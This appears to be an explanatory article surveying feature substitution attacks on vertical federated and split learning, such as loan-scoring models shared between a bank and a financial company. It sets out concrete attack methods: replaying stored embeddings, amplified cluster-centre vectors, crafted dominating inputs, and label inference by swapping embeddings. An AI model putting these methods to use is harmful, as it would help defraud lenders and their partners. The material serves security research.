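# Feature substitution attacks in vertical federated and split learning

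## What is a feature substitution attack, and which systems are exposed to it?

A feature substitution attack changes a machine-learning prediction about one person by supplying another person's data. It is possible when several organisations score people jointly, each using its own records, and one of them cheats.

The usual example is a loan application. *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that holds its customers' savings and loan records, and a financial company that holds data on the same people's stocks and securities. The bank wants a better risk model and pays the company to contribute. They train a model together to predict whether an applicant should get a loan, without sharing their raw records. Suppose someone at the company sells favourable results to applicants the model would reject. When the bank asks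 about such an applicant, the company sends features it stored earlier from a different customer whom the model approved with high confidence. The bank's features are still genuine, but if the company's features carry enough weight, the model's result changes from "not qualified" to "pass".

Qiu and colleagues call this a replay attack. It is the plainest form of feature substitution, because the stored values go out unaltered.

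### How a joint prediction comes about

The bank and the company are doing vertical federated learning, in which parties that hold different features of the same samples train a model and make predictions together without sharing raw data. A feature is an input variable, and a sample here is a person. The label party owns the labels, which are known outcomes such as who repaid, and uses the predictions. A feature party supplies only features. Papers also call these the "active" and "passive" parties, or the "task" and "data" parties. A party's role does not depend on what type of institution it is. In an example from *Vertical Federated Learning for Effectiveness, Security, Applicability* (Ye, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a mall predicts whether a shopper will buy a tie, and a bank and a video platform are the feature parties.

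Before training, the parties have to find the people they have in common, usually by private set intersection, a cryptographic protocol that reveals the shared IDs and hides the rest. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the parties agree on a key such as an account or device number, write it in the same format and turn it into a coded token, which then serves as the sample's ID. This matching establishes that both parties have a record under a given ID, but it doesn't ensure that the numbers a party later sends under that ID come from that record. Feature substitution attacks exploit this gap.

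The model is a neural network in several parts. Each party *i* runs a bottom model f_i on its own features x_i. The output is a vector v_i, the embedding, which the party sends on in place of the raw features. A top model combines the embeddings of all N parties:

v_i = f_i(x_i)

prediction = top(v_1, ..., v_N)

The prediction is a set of confidence scores, one probability for each class (such as "pass" and "not qualified"). The embeddings can be small. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, each has 16 numbers, regardless of the number of input features.

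If the top model is trainable, the system is the same as split learning, in which different parties hold parts of one neural network and exchange intermediate outputs and gradients. In their survey *Vertical Federated Learning*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022) treat this as one of the field's main variants. Other systems add up the parties' outputs with a fixed function or train decision trees jointly. Qiu and colleagues tested only neural networks, so applying their success rates to tree models would require further evidence.

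A round of training, in Huang and colleagues' account, runs as follows:

1. The label party sends the feature party the IDs of the samples for this round.
2. Both parties look up their features for those IDs and compute embeddings.
3. A coordinator, typically a company that runs a federated learning platform, joins the embeddings and forwards them to the label party.
4. The label party's top model computes predictions.
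5. The label party compares the predictions with the labels and computes the error.
6. The label party sends back a gradient, which records how the error changes with each number in the feature party's embedding, and both parties adjust their models.

A prediction about a new applicant repeats only the first four steps, in which the feature party receives an ID and returns an embedding. Qiu and colleagues put the top model on a neutral server, while the survey by Liu and colleagues leaves it with the label party. In both layouts, the top model uses whatever vector the feature party chooses to send.

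The labels stay with the label party, but it is less settled who sees the confidence scores. Qiu and colleagues think it reasonable that a feature party would see them, because it needs the probabilities for its own further decisions in consulting-like services and because the scores are used to value the data, which determines each participant's profit. They also study a stricter setting, in which the feature party sees no scores and knows the true labels of only about 1% of the samples.

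Many systems encrypt the embeddings and gradients that the parties exchange, which protects against snooping but does little against false inputs. Liu and colleagues point out in their survey, in connection with backdoor attacks, that cryptographic defences preserve the computed outputs. The same reasoning applies to substitution, because an encrypted wrong embedding gives the same wrong prediction as an unencrypted one. Encryption can even make defence harder because, as Qiu and colleagues note, the embedding may then be unreadable to anyone who wants to inspect it.

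### Why the attacker can leave training alone

In horizontal federated learning, the better-known kind, the parties hold the same features for different people. The standard example is Google's use of it to train a next-word predictor on mobile phones. The participants exchange model parameters during training, and each ends up with a full copy of the model. Each then makes predictions on its own, so an attacker can influence another participant's predictions only by tampering with the model during training.

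In the vertical setting, no party holds the full model. The company keeps f_i for its own features, and the bank has its own bottom model and perhaps the top one. The bank therefore has to query the company about every new applicant for as long as the service runs, and the company can cheat on any of those queries.

Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Trigger Essential?*, build their attack on this difference. Earlier work on vertical systems had mostly copied the horizontal pattern and planted a trigger in the model during training. Their attacker follows the protocol throughout training, only recording its own embeddings, and swaps embeddings once predictions begin. They present this as the first observation that triggers are not essential in vertical systems. That seems too strong, since Qiu and colleagues' basic replay attack also leaves training untouched. However, the newer attack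 sends an amplified and perturbed average of many stored embeddings, while replay sends a single real one.

In the notation above, let *u* be the applicant, *w* the earlier customer and *a* the attacking party. The top model should receive v_1(u), ..., v_a(u), ..., v_N(u). Under attack, it receives v_a(w) in place of v_a(u), while the other embeddings still come from *u*. The source class is the one *u* would receive without the attack, and the target class is the one the attacker wants. The attacker can replace *u*'s raw features with *w*'s before they enter the bottom model, or replace the embedding afterwards. A trained bottom model gives the same output for the same input, so the top model receives the same vector either way.

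### What the attacker controls

The standard threat model has one malicious feature party. It controls only its own data and bottom model, and cannot read or alter the other parties' features, their bottom models, the top model or the labels. It behaves honestly until prediction time, though it may keep and study whatever it legitimately receives while the parties match IDs and train. For the 2026 attack, Liu and colleagues assume that feature parties do not collude with each other. Huang and colleagues assume that the coordinator does not collude with anyone.

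This attacker is fairly weak because its substituted features have to outweigh the other half of the input, which is genuine and which it never sees. But it can tell which sample each request is for, so it can substitute features for the one applicant who paid and answer honestly for everybody else. A handful of altered predictions among many thousands would hardly change the model's average accuracy, which is the figure a bank would be most likely to watch.

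An employee or intruder with access to the machine that answers the bank's requests would have all the control that the threat model grants, so the company as a whole need not be dishonest. *VTarbel*, a 2025 paper on attacks at prediction time, assumes that an attacker has compromised the feature party. It describes a simple motive, which is to get a borrower a loan by changing the model's prediction from "high risk" to "low risk".

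Qiu and colleagues observe that lenders often accept only one application from a person within a given period, so the attacker cannot try out substitutes on the applicant until one works. It has to prepare them in advance on other people. In some of their experiments, the attacker is stronger than the one described above because it also tampers with training to make the top model more sensitive to its features.

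### How substitution differs from other attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the true input, usually a small one, chosen to make the model err. Huang and colleagues' own attack is of this type: the feature party adds computed noise to its data and its bottom model to lower the bank's accuracy in general, without targeting a particular class. A replayed embedding contains no computed noise. The agreed bottom model produced it from a real record, but that record belongs to someone else. Qiu and colleagues expect this to make replay harder to detect when the receiver checks that data are authentic.

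Feature substitution works even when all parties trained the model honestly. A training-time backdoor, by contrast, requires the attacker to interfere with training so that the model learns to respond to a planted pattern, the trigger, which the attacker later adds to chosen samples. A defender can look for traces of that interference in the training data or in the model.

Privacy attacks try to extract information without changing the prediction. For example, a feature party may try to infer the labels from the gradients it receives, or a label party may try to reconstruct the other side's raw features. In practice, a privacy attack can also help with feature substitution, because an attacker who has inferred labels knows which stored embeddings are worth sending.

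Free-riding resembles feature substitution because free-riders also send features that do not belong to the sample. *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* (Wu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes participants who submit random or inferred data to obtain a model without contributing meaningfully to it. Unlike substitution attackers, they have no target class and do not care what the model predicts.

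### Where such systems are in use

The best-documented user is WeBank, a bank in Shenzhen. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, WeBank works with an invoice agency to build risk models for its business customers. The 2026 paper by Liu and colleagues also cites WeBank's risk control for loans to small and micro enterprises. This is the same as the loan example, except that the applicant is a firm.

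It is hard to establish how many other systems are running, and the literature is contradictory. The 2022 survey, some of whose authors worked at WeBank, reported that the number of commercial projects had grown significantly. Huang and colleagues, two of whom work at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, call the technique widely used in e-commerce, healthcare and finance. Wu and colleagues, who also include a WeBank author, write that "very few" systems have reached real-world use and conclude that the algorithms are not ready for widespread deployment. They cite two earlier reviews for "very few", but one of these, the survey by Ye and colleagues, describes extensive application across domains. None of these papers gives a count of live systems. The lower estimate is probably safer, if only because a WeBank researcher has little reason to understate the use of a technique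 that WeBank relies on.

Both Wu and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues consider two parties the most common case in practice. With only two parties, the label party can compare what the other party sends only with its own features.

Wu and colleagues also measured how well records match across organisations. They sampled 1,000 databases at a time from a public collection extracted from Wikidata and treated each as a party. Among the pairs that could plausibly collaborate, 70.9% had features in common but no exactly matching records, and only 0.2% matched in full. Wikidata tables are not customer files, so these figures are weak evidence about banks, where a phone number can serve as an exact ID. They are more relevant to records about houses, routes or products, which the parties may have to match by similarity. In such a system a feature party can send the wrong record by mistake, so one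 that does it deliberately could claim it was an error.

Under the pay-as-you-go practice that Huang and colleagues describe, the label party sends the IDs it wants scored and pays for each one. The attacker therefore earns the same fee for a substituted embedding as for a true one, unless the label party detects the substitution and reclaims the money. Time pressure makes detection harder. In Huang and colleagues' example of credit-card fraud scoring, the bank must approve or decline each transaction within a strict time limit, and requests come in bursts during sales and shopping festivals.

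None of these works documents a feature party substituting records in a live system. The evidence that the attack works comes from experiments, mostly on public datasets that the researchers divided between simulated parties. The lack of reported cases is only weak reassurance, because a loan approved on somebody else's portfolio would look much like any other bad loan if it went bad. Qiu and colleagues also point out that in a two-party system, a wrong prediction does not reveal whether a participant cheated.

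## Why can one party's features decide a joint prediction?

A joint model combines evidence from all parties, so one party decides the result whenever its evidence is strong enough to outweigh the rest. The required strength is easiest to see in a linear model, where one line of algebra gives the exact condition.

### The condition for a linear model

The simplest vertical system is a logistic regression that two parties run together. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *ADI*, describe a version in which each party multiplies its features by its own weights and sends the sum to a coordinator. Let *a* be the attacker's sum and *b* the bank's. Then:

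z = a + b

probability of approval = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probability exceeds one half when z is above zero. If the attacker sends a stored value a* in place of *a*, the model therefore approves the applicant when

a* > −b

Suppose the bank's records give an applicant b = −2 and the company's true record gives a = −0.5. Then z = −2.5, and the probability of approval is 0.08. A stored record with a* = 1.5 raises the probability to 0.38, which is still a rejection. A stored record with a* = 3 raises it to 0.73, and the applicant gets the loan.

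The applicant's true value *a* does not appear in the condition, so a terrible portfolio is no harder to hide than a mediocre one. Only the bank's side can make the substitution harder. The bank can do this by raising its approval threshold. If it approves only above a probability of 0.9, z has to exceed about 2.2, and the stored record needs an a* above 4.2.

Whether the company has such a record depends on the weights the model learned. A replayed record comes from a real customer, which limits how extreme its values can be, so if the company's features have small weights, a* stays low whichever customer it picks. Qiu and colleagues saw this in a classifier of Android apps, where one party held statistics on each app's permissions and the other held its text description. The permissions matter much more to the classification. Replay always succeeded for the party that held them, but only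 22% of the time for the party that held the descriptions. Both attackers had also tampered with training.

The attacker usually replays features from a customer whom the joint model approved with high confidence. This can fail because that confidence depends on a + b, not on a alone. A customer with a = 0.5 and b = 3.5 has an approval probability of 0.98, almost entirely because of the bank's evidence. If the company replays that customer's features for the applicant above, z is −1.5 and the probability is only 0.18.

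With more than two classes, each class *c* has its own score a_c + b_c, and the highest score wins. The attacker then has to beat every rival of the target class *t* at once:

a*_t − a*_c > b_c − b_t, for every class c other than t

Features that favour the target class may also favour a similar class. Qiu and colleagues suspect that replayed features can therefore make a multi-class model predict a third class instead of the target.

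### Dilution among several parties

Some systems with *k* parties average the embeddings before the top model scores them. Let s_i be the score that party *i*'s embedding would get on its own. A linear top model then computes

z = (s_1 + s_2 + ... + s_k) / k

Replacing one embedding changes z by only (s* − s_a) / k. Dividing by *k* does not affect the sign of z, so what matters is whether the substitute outweighs the sum of the honest scores. If the k − 1 honest parties oppose the target with an average strength of *m*, the attack succeeds when

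s* > (k − 1) × m

Suppose every honest party contributes −1 and the attacker substitutes a stored embedding that contributes 1.5. With one honest party, z is 0.25 and the probability of approval is 0.56, so the attack succeeds. With three honest parties, z is −0.375 and the probability falls to 0.41, so the same substitution fails.

Liu and colleagues' 2026 attack compensates for dilution by multiplying the malicious embedding by a factor. With one attacker among four feature parties, the success rate rose with the factor and mostly levelled off past 3, the ratio of honest to malicious parties. The linear formula also gives 3 if a typical target-class embedding is about as strong as a typical honest one. Much larger factors lowered the success rate, which the formula does not predict. Liu and colleagues suggest that oversized embeddings can produce wrong classes other than the target and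 are easier to detect.

However, the number of parties is only a rough guide to dilution. Bottom models train with the top model, so a party with informative features can learn to send larger embeddings and have more than an equal influence on the average. Other systems, including the one Qiu and colleagues tested, join the embeddings end to end, and the top model learns separate weights for each party. In both designs, the attacker has to overcome the honest parties' total score. Dividing the bank's features among nine subsidiaries would leave that total unchanged in a linear model, which may help explain why Qiu and colleagues' attacks did not weaken when more parties shared the features that the attacker lacked. Honest parties' scores also cancel out when they disagree, which makes the attack easier.

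### When the top model is nonlinear

Many top models are neural networks with a hidden layer. Their output is not a sum of separate contributions from the two parties, so the effect of a stored embedding depends on the embeddings it is combined with.

Two extreme cases show the range, and a small network can compute both exactly with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged.

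- **z = min(a, b).** Both parties have to favour approval. No stored record can help the applicant with b = −2, whose probability stays at 0.12 or below.
- **z = max(a, b).** One favourable party is enough. The stored record with a* = 1.5, which failed in the linear model, now gives a probability of 0.82. Extra honest parties dilute nothing, because one high score beats any number of low ones.

A trained network could behave like either of these, or like one for some applicants and the other for the rest. In honest training, both parties' features come from the same person, so a very favourable portfolio rarely appears beside very unfavourable bank records. The network therefore has to extrapolate when an attacker creates that combination.

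Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, tested how ordinary, non-federated networks behave when an attacker controls one of their three sources. One network recognised actions in a kitchen from video frames, motion and sound, and others detected objects on the road or judged sentiment. A small computed change to any single source could outweigh correct information from the other two. Under the same attack, a network with three sources did not always do better than a network with one. But the attacker computed those changes from the model's own gradients, which a company replaying stored records cannot do. The experiment therefore shows that two unaltered sources do not guarantee protection, but it doesn't show that replayed records would outweigh them.

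Pang and colleagues point out that in jointly trained decision trees, some samples never reach a branch that depends on the attacker's features, so the attacker cannot change the result for them. For samples that do reach one, the attacker can use its knowledge of its own part of the tree to choose features that lead to the result it wants.

### Inputs that win against almost anything

An attacker who doesn't know *b* would like a substitute that wins whatever *b* turns out to be. Pang and colleagues call this an adversarial dominating input. Formally, an attacker's input x_A* dominates when

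Var[ f(x_A*, x_B) ] ≤ ε

where f is the model's score for the target class, the variance runs over all the data x_B that the honest parties might hold, and ε is a small number. In other words, the score hardly moves when the honest parties' data change.

The experiments use a second definition because low variance does not determine which class the joint model predicts. Under this definition, an input dominates if the joint model outputs the target class for at least 95% of the honest party's test records when the attacker sends that input alongside each of them. A stricter version requires 99%.

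For logistic regression, the linear condition suggests that such inputs exist. Suppose *b* lies between −4 and 4 for every customer. With a* = 3, the probability of approval ranges from 0.27 to more than 0.99, so the bank's records still strongly affect the prediction. With a* = 8, the probability is at least 0.98 for everyone. To make this precise, Pang and colleagues approximate the honest party's data with a mixture of bell curves, derive the variance of the output, and show that this variance shrinks to zero as the attacker's term grows without limit.

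The proof assumes that the attacker's features have some weight and can take values of any size, but the values in a real portfolio are limited. A second proof covers features confined to a range, but only if the range satisfies a further condition.

The proof for split learning also has a gap. It makes the attacker's term so negative that a ReLU unit outputs zero for every honest record. This removes the honest party's influence but also sets the target class's score to zero, so only the experiments support the claim that the attacker can obtain the class it wants.

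Pang and colleagues searched for dominating inputs in two ways. In the first, the attacker starts from one of its ordinary inputs and changes it in steps, pairing it with each of 20 sample records from the honest party. The attacker chooses the steps to bring the prediction closer to the target class and to make the output less sensitive to the honest record. It estimates the gradients for these steps from differences in the model's outputs, and it gets the sample records from accomplices among the bank's customers.

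The second method adapts fuzz testing, in which software developers mutate inputs and keep the ones that come closer to triggering a fault. This method keeps the mutations that reduce the honest party's influence. It needs the honest party's cooperation, so it serves as an audit tool. It found 2,320 dominating inputs in 92 hours.

These searches covered three kinds of system: logistic regression for the Credit and Vehicle datasets, split learning for NUS-WIDE, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and an extension of split learning that answers questions about images for VQA v2.0. The table gives the share of the attacker's inputs that dominate, first unaltered and then after the gradient search. The threshold is 95%, except for VQA v2.0, where an image must dominate every question about it.

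| Dataset | Attacker's data / honest party's data | Ordinary inputs | Crafted, within a normal range | Crafted, without limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 13 / 10 features of bank customers | 25.0% | 54.1% | 99.0% |
| Vehicle | 9 / 9 features of vehicle outlines | 0.86% | 87.1% | 96.4% |
| NUS-WIDE | image features / text tags | 0% | 40.0% | 45.2% |
| MNIST | left / right halves of handwritten digits | 0.87% | 33.9% | 78.8% |
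| CIFAR-10 | left / right halves of photographs | 2.63% | 91.3% | 97.7% |
| VQA v2.0 | images / questions | 0.80% | 10.9% | 41.5% |

Twenty sample records are enough to prepare an input that dominates thousands of others because similar changes to the attacker's features work against many different records. In a linear model, the same change raises *a* regardless of what the bank holds. Pang and colleagues found something similar in neural networks. The changes needed against different honest records were closely correlated, and combinations of five basic directions were enough to dominate over 80% of the honest inputs on MNIST and nearly all of them on CIFAR-10.

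### Strong inputs and weak opposition

Most stored embeddings are not dominating inputs. In the linear model, a stored value a* produces the attacker's desired prediction only for customers whose *b* is above −a*. An ordinary left half of an MNIST digit dominated 47.5% of the right halves on average, so its success depended heavily on which right half it was paired with. Standard adversarial examples, which an attacker computes against one honest record, did no better than random values. Averaged over the six datasets, both dominated about 42% of honest inputs, compared with 82% for the crafted dominating inputs.

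The figure for ordinary inputs on Credit is probably high because five in six customers in that dataset belong to one class, so most of the bank's records already lean towards it. Ordinary inputs dominated 82.4% of the bank's records on average, which is close to the majority class's share. Even among random values drawn from the attacker's feature ranges, 52.7% passed the 95% threshold. Pang and colleagues call such inputs false positives and attribute them to the small dataset and the two-class task, but the class imbalance seems at least as likely a cause. An attacker gains nothing by winning approval for people the bank would have approved anyway, so a fair measure of an attack counts only samples from the source class.

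Pang and colleagues conclude that dominating inputs are rare among ordinary data when the model is well trained and the features are fairly divided. Replay can still work, because an attacker with thousands of stored records needs only one that dominates for its target class, provided it can tell which one. On MNIST, about nine in every thousand ordinary inputs dominated. The attacker doesn't always need a dominating input, either. If an applicant is just below the bank's cut-off, a record slightly better than the true one is enough.

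### The effect on payment

Some systems pay each party according to how much its data contributed to a prediction, so an attacker can earn more by submitting a dominating input than an honest one. The frameworks that Pang and colleagues used had no payment module, so they estimated each party's share from how sensitive the output was to that party's data. On NUS-WIDE, the attacker's share rose from 0.49 with ordinary inputs to 0.86 with dominating ones. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.43 to 0.75, and on VQA v2.0 only from 0.28 to 0.35.

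They report a similar jump on Credit, from 0.46 to 0.86. This is puzzling because in a logistic regression, the output's sensitivity to each party's features is proportional to that party's fixed weights, so a share based on plain sensitivity should be the same for every input.

For VQA v2.0 they also used a more convincing measure, which replaces one party's data with another sample's and checks how the prediction changes. The attacker's share of the reward was 0.51 when both sides used ordinary inputs, and rose to 100% when the attacker used dominating images. This follows almost directly from the definition of a dominating input, which determines the prediction whatever the other party sends. A scheme designed to reward useful data would therefore give the largest reward to data that make everyone else's irrelevant.

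### Is this the Byzantine generals problem?

Qiu and colleagues present their attacks as a form of the Byzantine generals problem, a classic problem about distributed systems with unreliable members. A commanding general sends an order to *n* − 1 lieutenants, and some of the generals may be traitors who send false messages. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, which must be the commander's if the commander is loyal. Lamport and colleagues, who formulated the problem, showed that meeting both conditions with *m* traitors requires more than 3*m* generals, so at least four are needed if there is one traitor.

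By that count, a system with two parties cannot withstand a dishonest one, and the loan example does look similar. The bank's features favour rejection, the company's favour approval, and nothing in the protocol shows who is lying. Qiu and colleagues liken this to the two generals paradox, in which two loyal generals must agree on a time to attack but can communicate only through a messenger who may never make it across enemy territory. The comparison is a poor fit because in a vertical system the messages arrive, but one of them may be false.

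The original problem fits better, though only in part. The generals struggle to agree, whereas in a vertical system one top model computes a single prediction for every party, so the danger is a wrong prediction rather than disagreement. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that consensus has no clear definition in this setting, and that even among generals the 3m bound does not guarantee a correct decision.

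The parties also have unequal influence on the joint prediction, because the trained weights determine how much each one counts. Pang and colleagues had both parties in a two-party MNIST system send dominating inputs at the same time. The party with the right halves of the images determined the prediction in about 70% of cases, and the party with the left halves determined it in the rest.

The biggest difference from the Byzantine generals problem is that honest parties can disagree. When a loyal commander gives every lieutenant the same order, conflicting reports of that order prove that somebody lied. Feature parties, however, hold different information. A customer may have little in savings but an excellent portfolio, and the bank pays the company to learn about such cases. The bank knows that its own records are genuine, but it can't tell from the disagreement whether the company's features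 belong to this applicant. A neutral server that runs the top model can't verify either party's features.

Adding parties helps only if their information overlaps. Yang and colleagues trained a network to recognise which of three sources was inconsistent with the other two and leave it out of the prediction. On action recognition, this improved robustness to attacks on a single source by 7.8% to 25.2% over earlier methods. The sources could be checked against each other because the video frames, motion and sound all record the same event. In the Byzantine generals problem, three participants are too few to tolerate one traitor, because the traitor can tell different generals different things, but here a single receiver sees all three sources. Four companies would be enough to meet the generals' bound, but if their data were unrelated, the bank would still have nothing to check the lying company's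 data against.

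## What must the attacker know about labels and predictions?

A feature party that wants to replay a stored record must know which of its records favour the target class. The company in the loan example has thousands of portfolios on file but no list of who repaid their loans. Qiu and colleagues assume that an attacker with neither confidence scores nor labels cannot attack.

Some attackers also have to recognise the source class. For example, an attacker who wants to turn every rejection in a stream of requests into an approval, and leave the other predictions alone, has to identify which requests would be rejected. If an applicant has paid the company for a favourable result, the company can skip this step because it already knows whose features to replace.

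### Confidence scores

If the system returns confidence scores, the attacker can easily choose a record. The attacker answers requests honestly for a while and keeps the embeddings of samples whose score for the target class is above a threshold such as 0.9. This requires only one pass over the samples. On a dataset of company bankruptcies, the whole procedure took Qiu and colleagues about a second, including computing the scores and measuring the success rate.

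Scores also let the attacker construct an embedding instead of choosing a stored one. In what Qiu and colleagues call the generation attack, the attacker starts with a vector v of zeros, sends it for samples of the source class, and adjusts one number at a time. To find the direction of each adjustment, it compares two predictions:

slope_i = [ℓ(v + h·e_i) − ℓ(v − h·e_i)] / 2h

Here ℓ is the highest score among the rival classes minus the score of the target class, h is a small step, and e_i is a vector that changes only the i-th number. They allowed 300 adjustments, which required 600 predictions. In a live system, the attacker would have to send these test vectors in response to real requests, which would distort the predictions for other people. Replay avoids this because the attacker can collect records while behaving honestly.

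If the label party returns only the predicted class, the attacker can see which records were assigned to the target class but not which of them scored highest for it. If the label party returns nothing, the attacker needs labels from another source.

### A small labelled sample

When the attacker had no scores, Qiu and colleagues gave it the true labels of 1% of the training samples. For CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, this meant 500 images, 50 from each class. They suggest that a financial company could get such labels from customers, for example by posing as a wealth-management adviser and asking about their loans or total assets at the bank.

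The attacker uses the labelled sample to train a stand-in for the joint model, which predicts the class from the attacker's embedding alone. Because there are so few labels, the attacker stretches them with mix-up, a technique that blends pairs of training samples and their labels:

x_new = λ·x_u + (1 − λ)·x_v

y_new = λ·y_u + (1 − λ)·y_v

With λ = 0.7, combining an approved customer with a rejected one produces an artificial customer who is 70% approved. The stand-in's scores then replace the missing confidence scores.

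The stand-in does not use the bank's features, so it cannot predict whether a stored record will outweigh a particular applicant's bank records. This may even help the attacker choose a record to replay, because the stand-in's confidence comes only from the attacker's features, whereas the joint model's confidence may come mostly from the bank's. Qiu and colleagues did not test this difference.

The generation attack did worse with the stand-in than with real scores. The attacks still worked well when the attacker's feature share was above 50%, or above 30% on two-class tasks. However, the attackers had also tampered with training by adding a noise pattern to the embeddings of samples they knew to be in the target class, so the results do not show how well an attacker who trained honestly would do with 1% of the labels.

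### Clusters in the attacker's own embeddings

Training gives the attacker some information about the classes. Gradients from the label party adjust the bottom model so that its embeddings help separate the classes, and samples of the same class tend to cluster. The triggerless attack that Liu and colleagues published in February 2026 exploits these clusters. Their attacker receives no confidence scores and knows the label of only one sample per class. It might buy these labeled samples, find them in public data, or receive them from its partners, who typically share a few samples before training starts.

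The attack has five steps:

1. During training, the attacker follows the protocol and saves its embeddings from the last pass through the data.
2. It runs the labelled examples through its bottom model. The resulting embeddings give it a starting point for each class.
3. It groups the saved embeddings around these points with a standard clustering algorithm, which gives every saved sample an inferred class.
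4. It computes the centre c_t of the target class's group, which is essentially an average of the embeddings in it.
5. At prediction time, it sends η·c_t + δ instead of the honest embedding.

The factor η amplifies the vector to offset the other parties' influence. The random noise δ differs each time, so the label party does not keep receiving the same vector.

The vector is a composite of stored embeddings. No customer's record ever produced it, so the attacker loses the main protection that an exact replay would give.

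Liu and colleagues tested the attack on four image datasets and on Criteo, a table of advertising click data. They divided the features at random among four feature parties for the images and three for Criteo, with one attacker in each case. The label party had no features of its own, unlike the bank in the loan example.

The baselines are three backdoor attacks that plant a trigger during training. VILLAIN adds a striped pattern of positive and negative numbers to the embedding. BadVFL puts a cross-shaped pattern into the most influential raw features, and BASL adds a vector derived from the centre of similar embeddings. The table gives the share of labels that the triggerless attacker inferred correctly, followed by the success rate of each attack.

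| Dataset | Labels inferred correctly | Triggerless | VILLAIN | BadVFL | BASL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 55.2% | 94.0% | 1.9% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 51.4% | 86.1% | 11.6% | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 20.7% | 85.1% | 7.9% | 9.2% | 9.1% |
| CINIC-10 (photographs) | 21.0% | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| Criteo (advertising clicks) | 65.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

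The triggerless results on images are strong but varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CINIC-10. Liu and colleagues also report 100% success on every dataset in a two-party system. That result means little, because the only feature party then holds all the features and the top model has no other input.

The Criteo result is also weak evidence. Attacks that almost always failed on images almost always succeeded on Criteo, which suggests that the dataset was easy to attack rather than that the attacks were good. In the baseline runs, the models recognised at least 99.7% of target-class samples during training, but their overall accuracy was only about 77.5%, so they must have done much worse on the other class. They were probably assigning many of its samples to the target class even without an attack.

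### Why wrong labels do little harm

On CIFAR-10, the triggerless attacker inferred only about 21% of the labels correctly, against 10% for random guessing, but still succeeded 85% of the time. Liu and colleagues explain that the attack depends much more on how the embeddings cluster than on each sample's label. The attacker needs only a usable cluster centre, whereas one who plants a trigger needs correct labels because the trigger has to go into samples of the target class.

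Averaging removes some of the errors. Suppose 21% of the target group really belong to the target class and the rest come evenly from the other nine classes. Let m be the mean of all embeddings and μ_t the true mean of the target class. The group's average is then

c_t = m + 0.12 × (μ_t − m)

The wrong samples largely cancel out, and the average still leans towards the target class, but only 12% as far as the true class mean does. Even after the attacker triples the vector, it leans little more than a third as far as a typical target-class embedding, which seems too weak to outweigh three honest parties.

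A better explanation is probably that the errors are systematic, because the attacker groups embeddings that resemble a genuine example of the target class. If the part of a truck that the attacker holds looks like part of a car, its embedding favours "car" in the top model, whatever the true label is. Such a sample counts as an error in label inference but can still be used in the attack. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their finding that raising the number of labelled examples per class from 1 to 450 helped only a little.

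Poor label inference weakens the attack more when the attacker wants to change only samples of the source class. To find them, the triggerless attacker compares each honest embedding with the class centres and picks the nearest. At 21% accuracy, most of its choices would be wrong, and it would alter many predictions that it meant to leave alone. Liu and colleagues report a separate success rate of 84% on CIFAR-10 for samples that truly belong to the source class, but this figure leaves out the samples chosen by mistake.

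### How much of the triggerless attack is new?

The replay attack by Qiu and colleagues already worked without a trigger, and they had also tried amplification. In their baseline "scale attack", the attacker multiplies the embedding of a random target-class sample by a factor such as 10. The 2026 paper cites two other works by Qiu and colleagues but not this one, which may explain its claim to be first.

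Liu and colleagues' attack needs less than the earlier ones. Qiu and colleagues' attacker either trained honestly and saw the confidence scores, or tampered with training and did not see them. Liu and colleagues' attacker neither sees the scores nor tampers with training, so a label party cannot rule out substitution by withholding the scores and watching for interference during training.

### Swapping embeddings to read the labels

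The gradients that a feature party receives in training can also reveal labels. In a logistic regression, the gradient for the attacker's sum *a* is p − y, where p is the predicted probability of approval and y is 1 for a customer labelled "approve" and 0 for one labelled "reject". Since p lies between 0 and 1, the gradient is negative for every "approve" and positive for every "reject", so a system that sends it unencrypted reveals all its training labels.

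When the top model is a neural network, the sign of the gradient is harder to interpret. *VILLAIN* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by substituting embeddings during training. The attacker wants to plant a trigger, but a feature party cannot change labels, so it must find samples that already belong to the target class. It starts with one known example of that class.

When sample *i* comes up in training, the attacker first sends its honest embedding and records the gradient g_i. The next time *i* comes up, it sends the embedding of the known example instead and records the new gradient ĝ_i. It concludes that *i* belongs to the target class if

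‖ĝ_i‖ / ‖g_i‖ ≤ θ and ‖g_i‖ ≤ μ

where the bars denote the length of the vector and θ and μ are thresholds. A small gradient means that the prediction agreed with the label. If *i* really is in the target class, the substitute also fits its label and the gradient stays small.

In the logistic regression, suppose one customer is labelled "approve" with a = 0.5 and b = 1, and another is labelled "reject" with a = −0.5 and b = −1. If the attacker sends the true values of a, both gradients have a size of 0.18. If it sends 1.5 for both customers instead, the gradient shrinks to 0.08 for the first and grows to 0.62 for the second.

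Each swap feeds a false embedding into training, so Bai and colleagues limit the number of swaps. A classifier picks the most promising samples, 14 out of every 128 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the attacker varies the embedding it sends. Of the CIFAR-10 samples that VILLAIN assigned to the target class, 96% belonged to it, compared with 68% for an earlier method that used only a classifier. On Give-Me-Some-Credit, a dataset about borrowers, the figures were 95% and 78%. The swaps lowered the joint model's accuracy by about 1 point on CIFAR-10 and 4 points on CINIC-10.

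VILLAIN thus uses substitution only to obtain a gradient. At prediction time, it adds its trigger to the honest embedding. A list of target-class samples compiled in this way would be just as useful for a replay attack, and the attacker would not need to plant a trigger. However, compiling the list would still require breaking the protocol during training, when the label party might notice.

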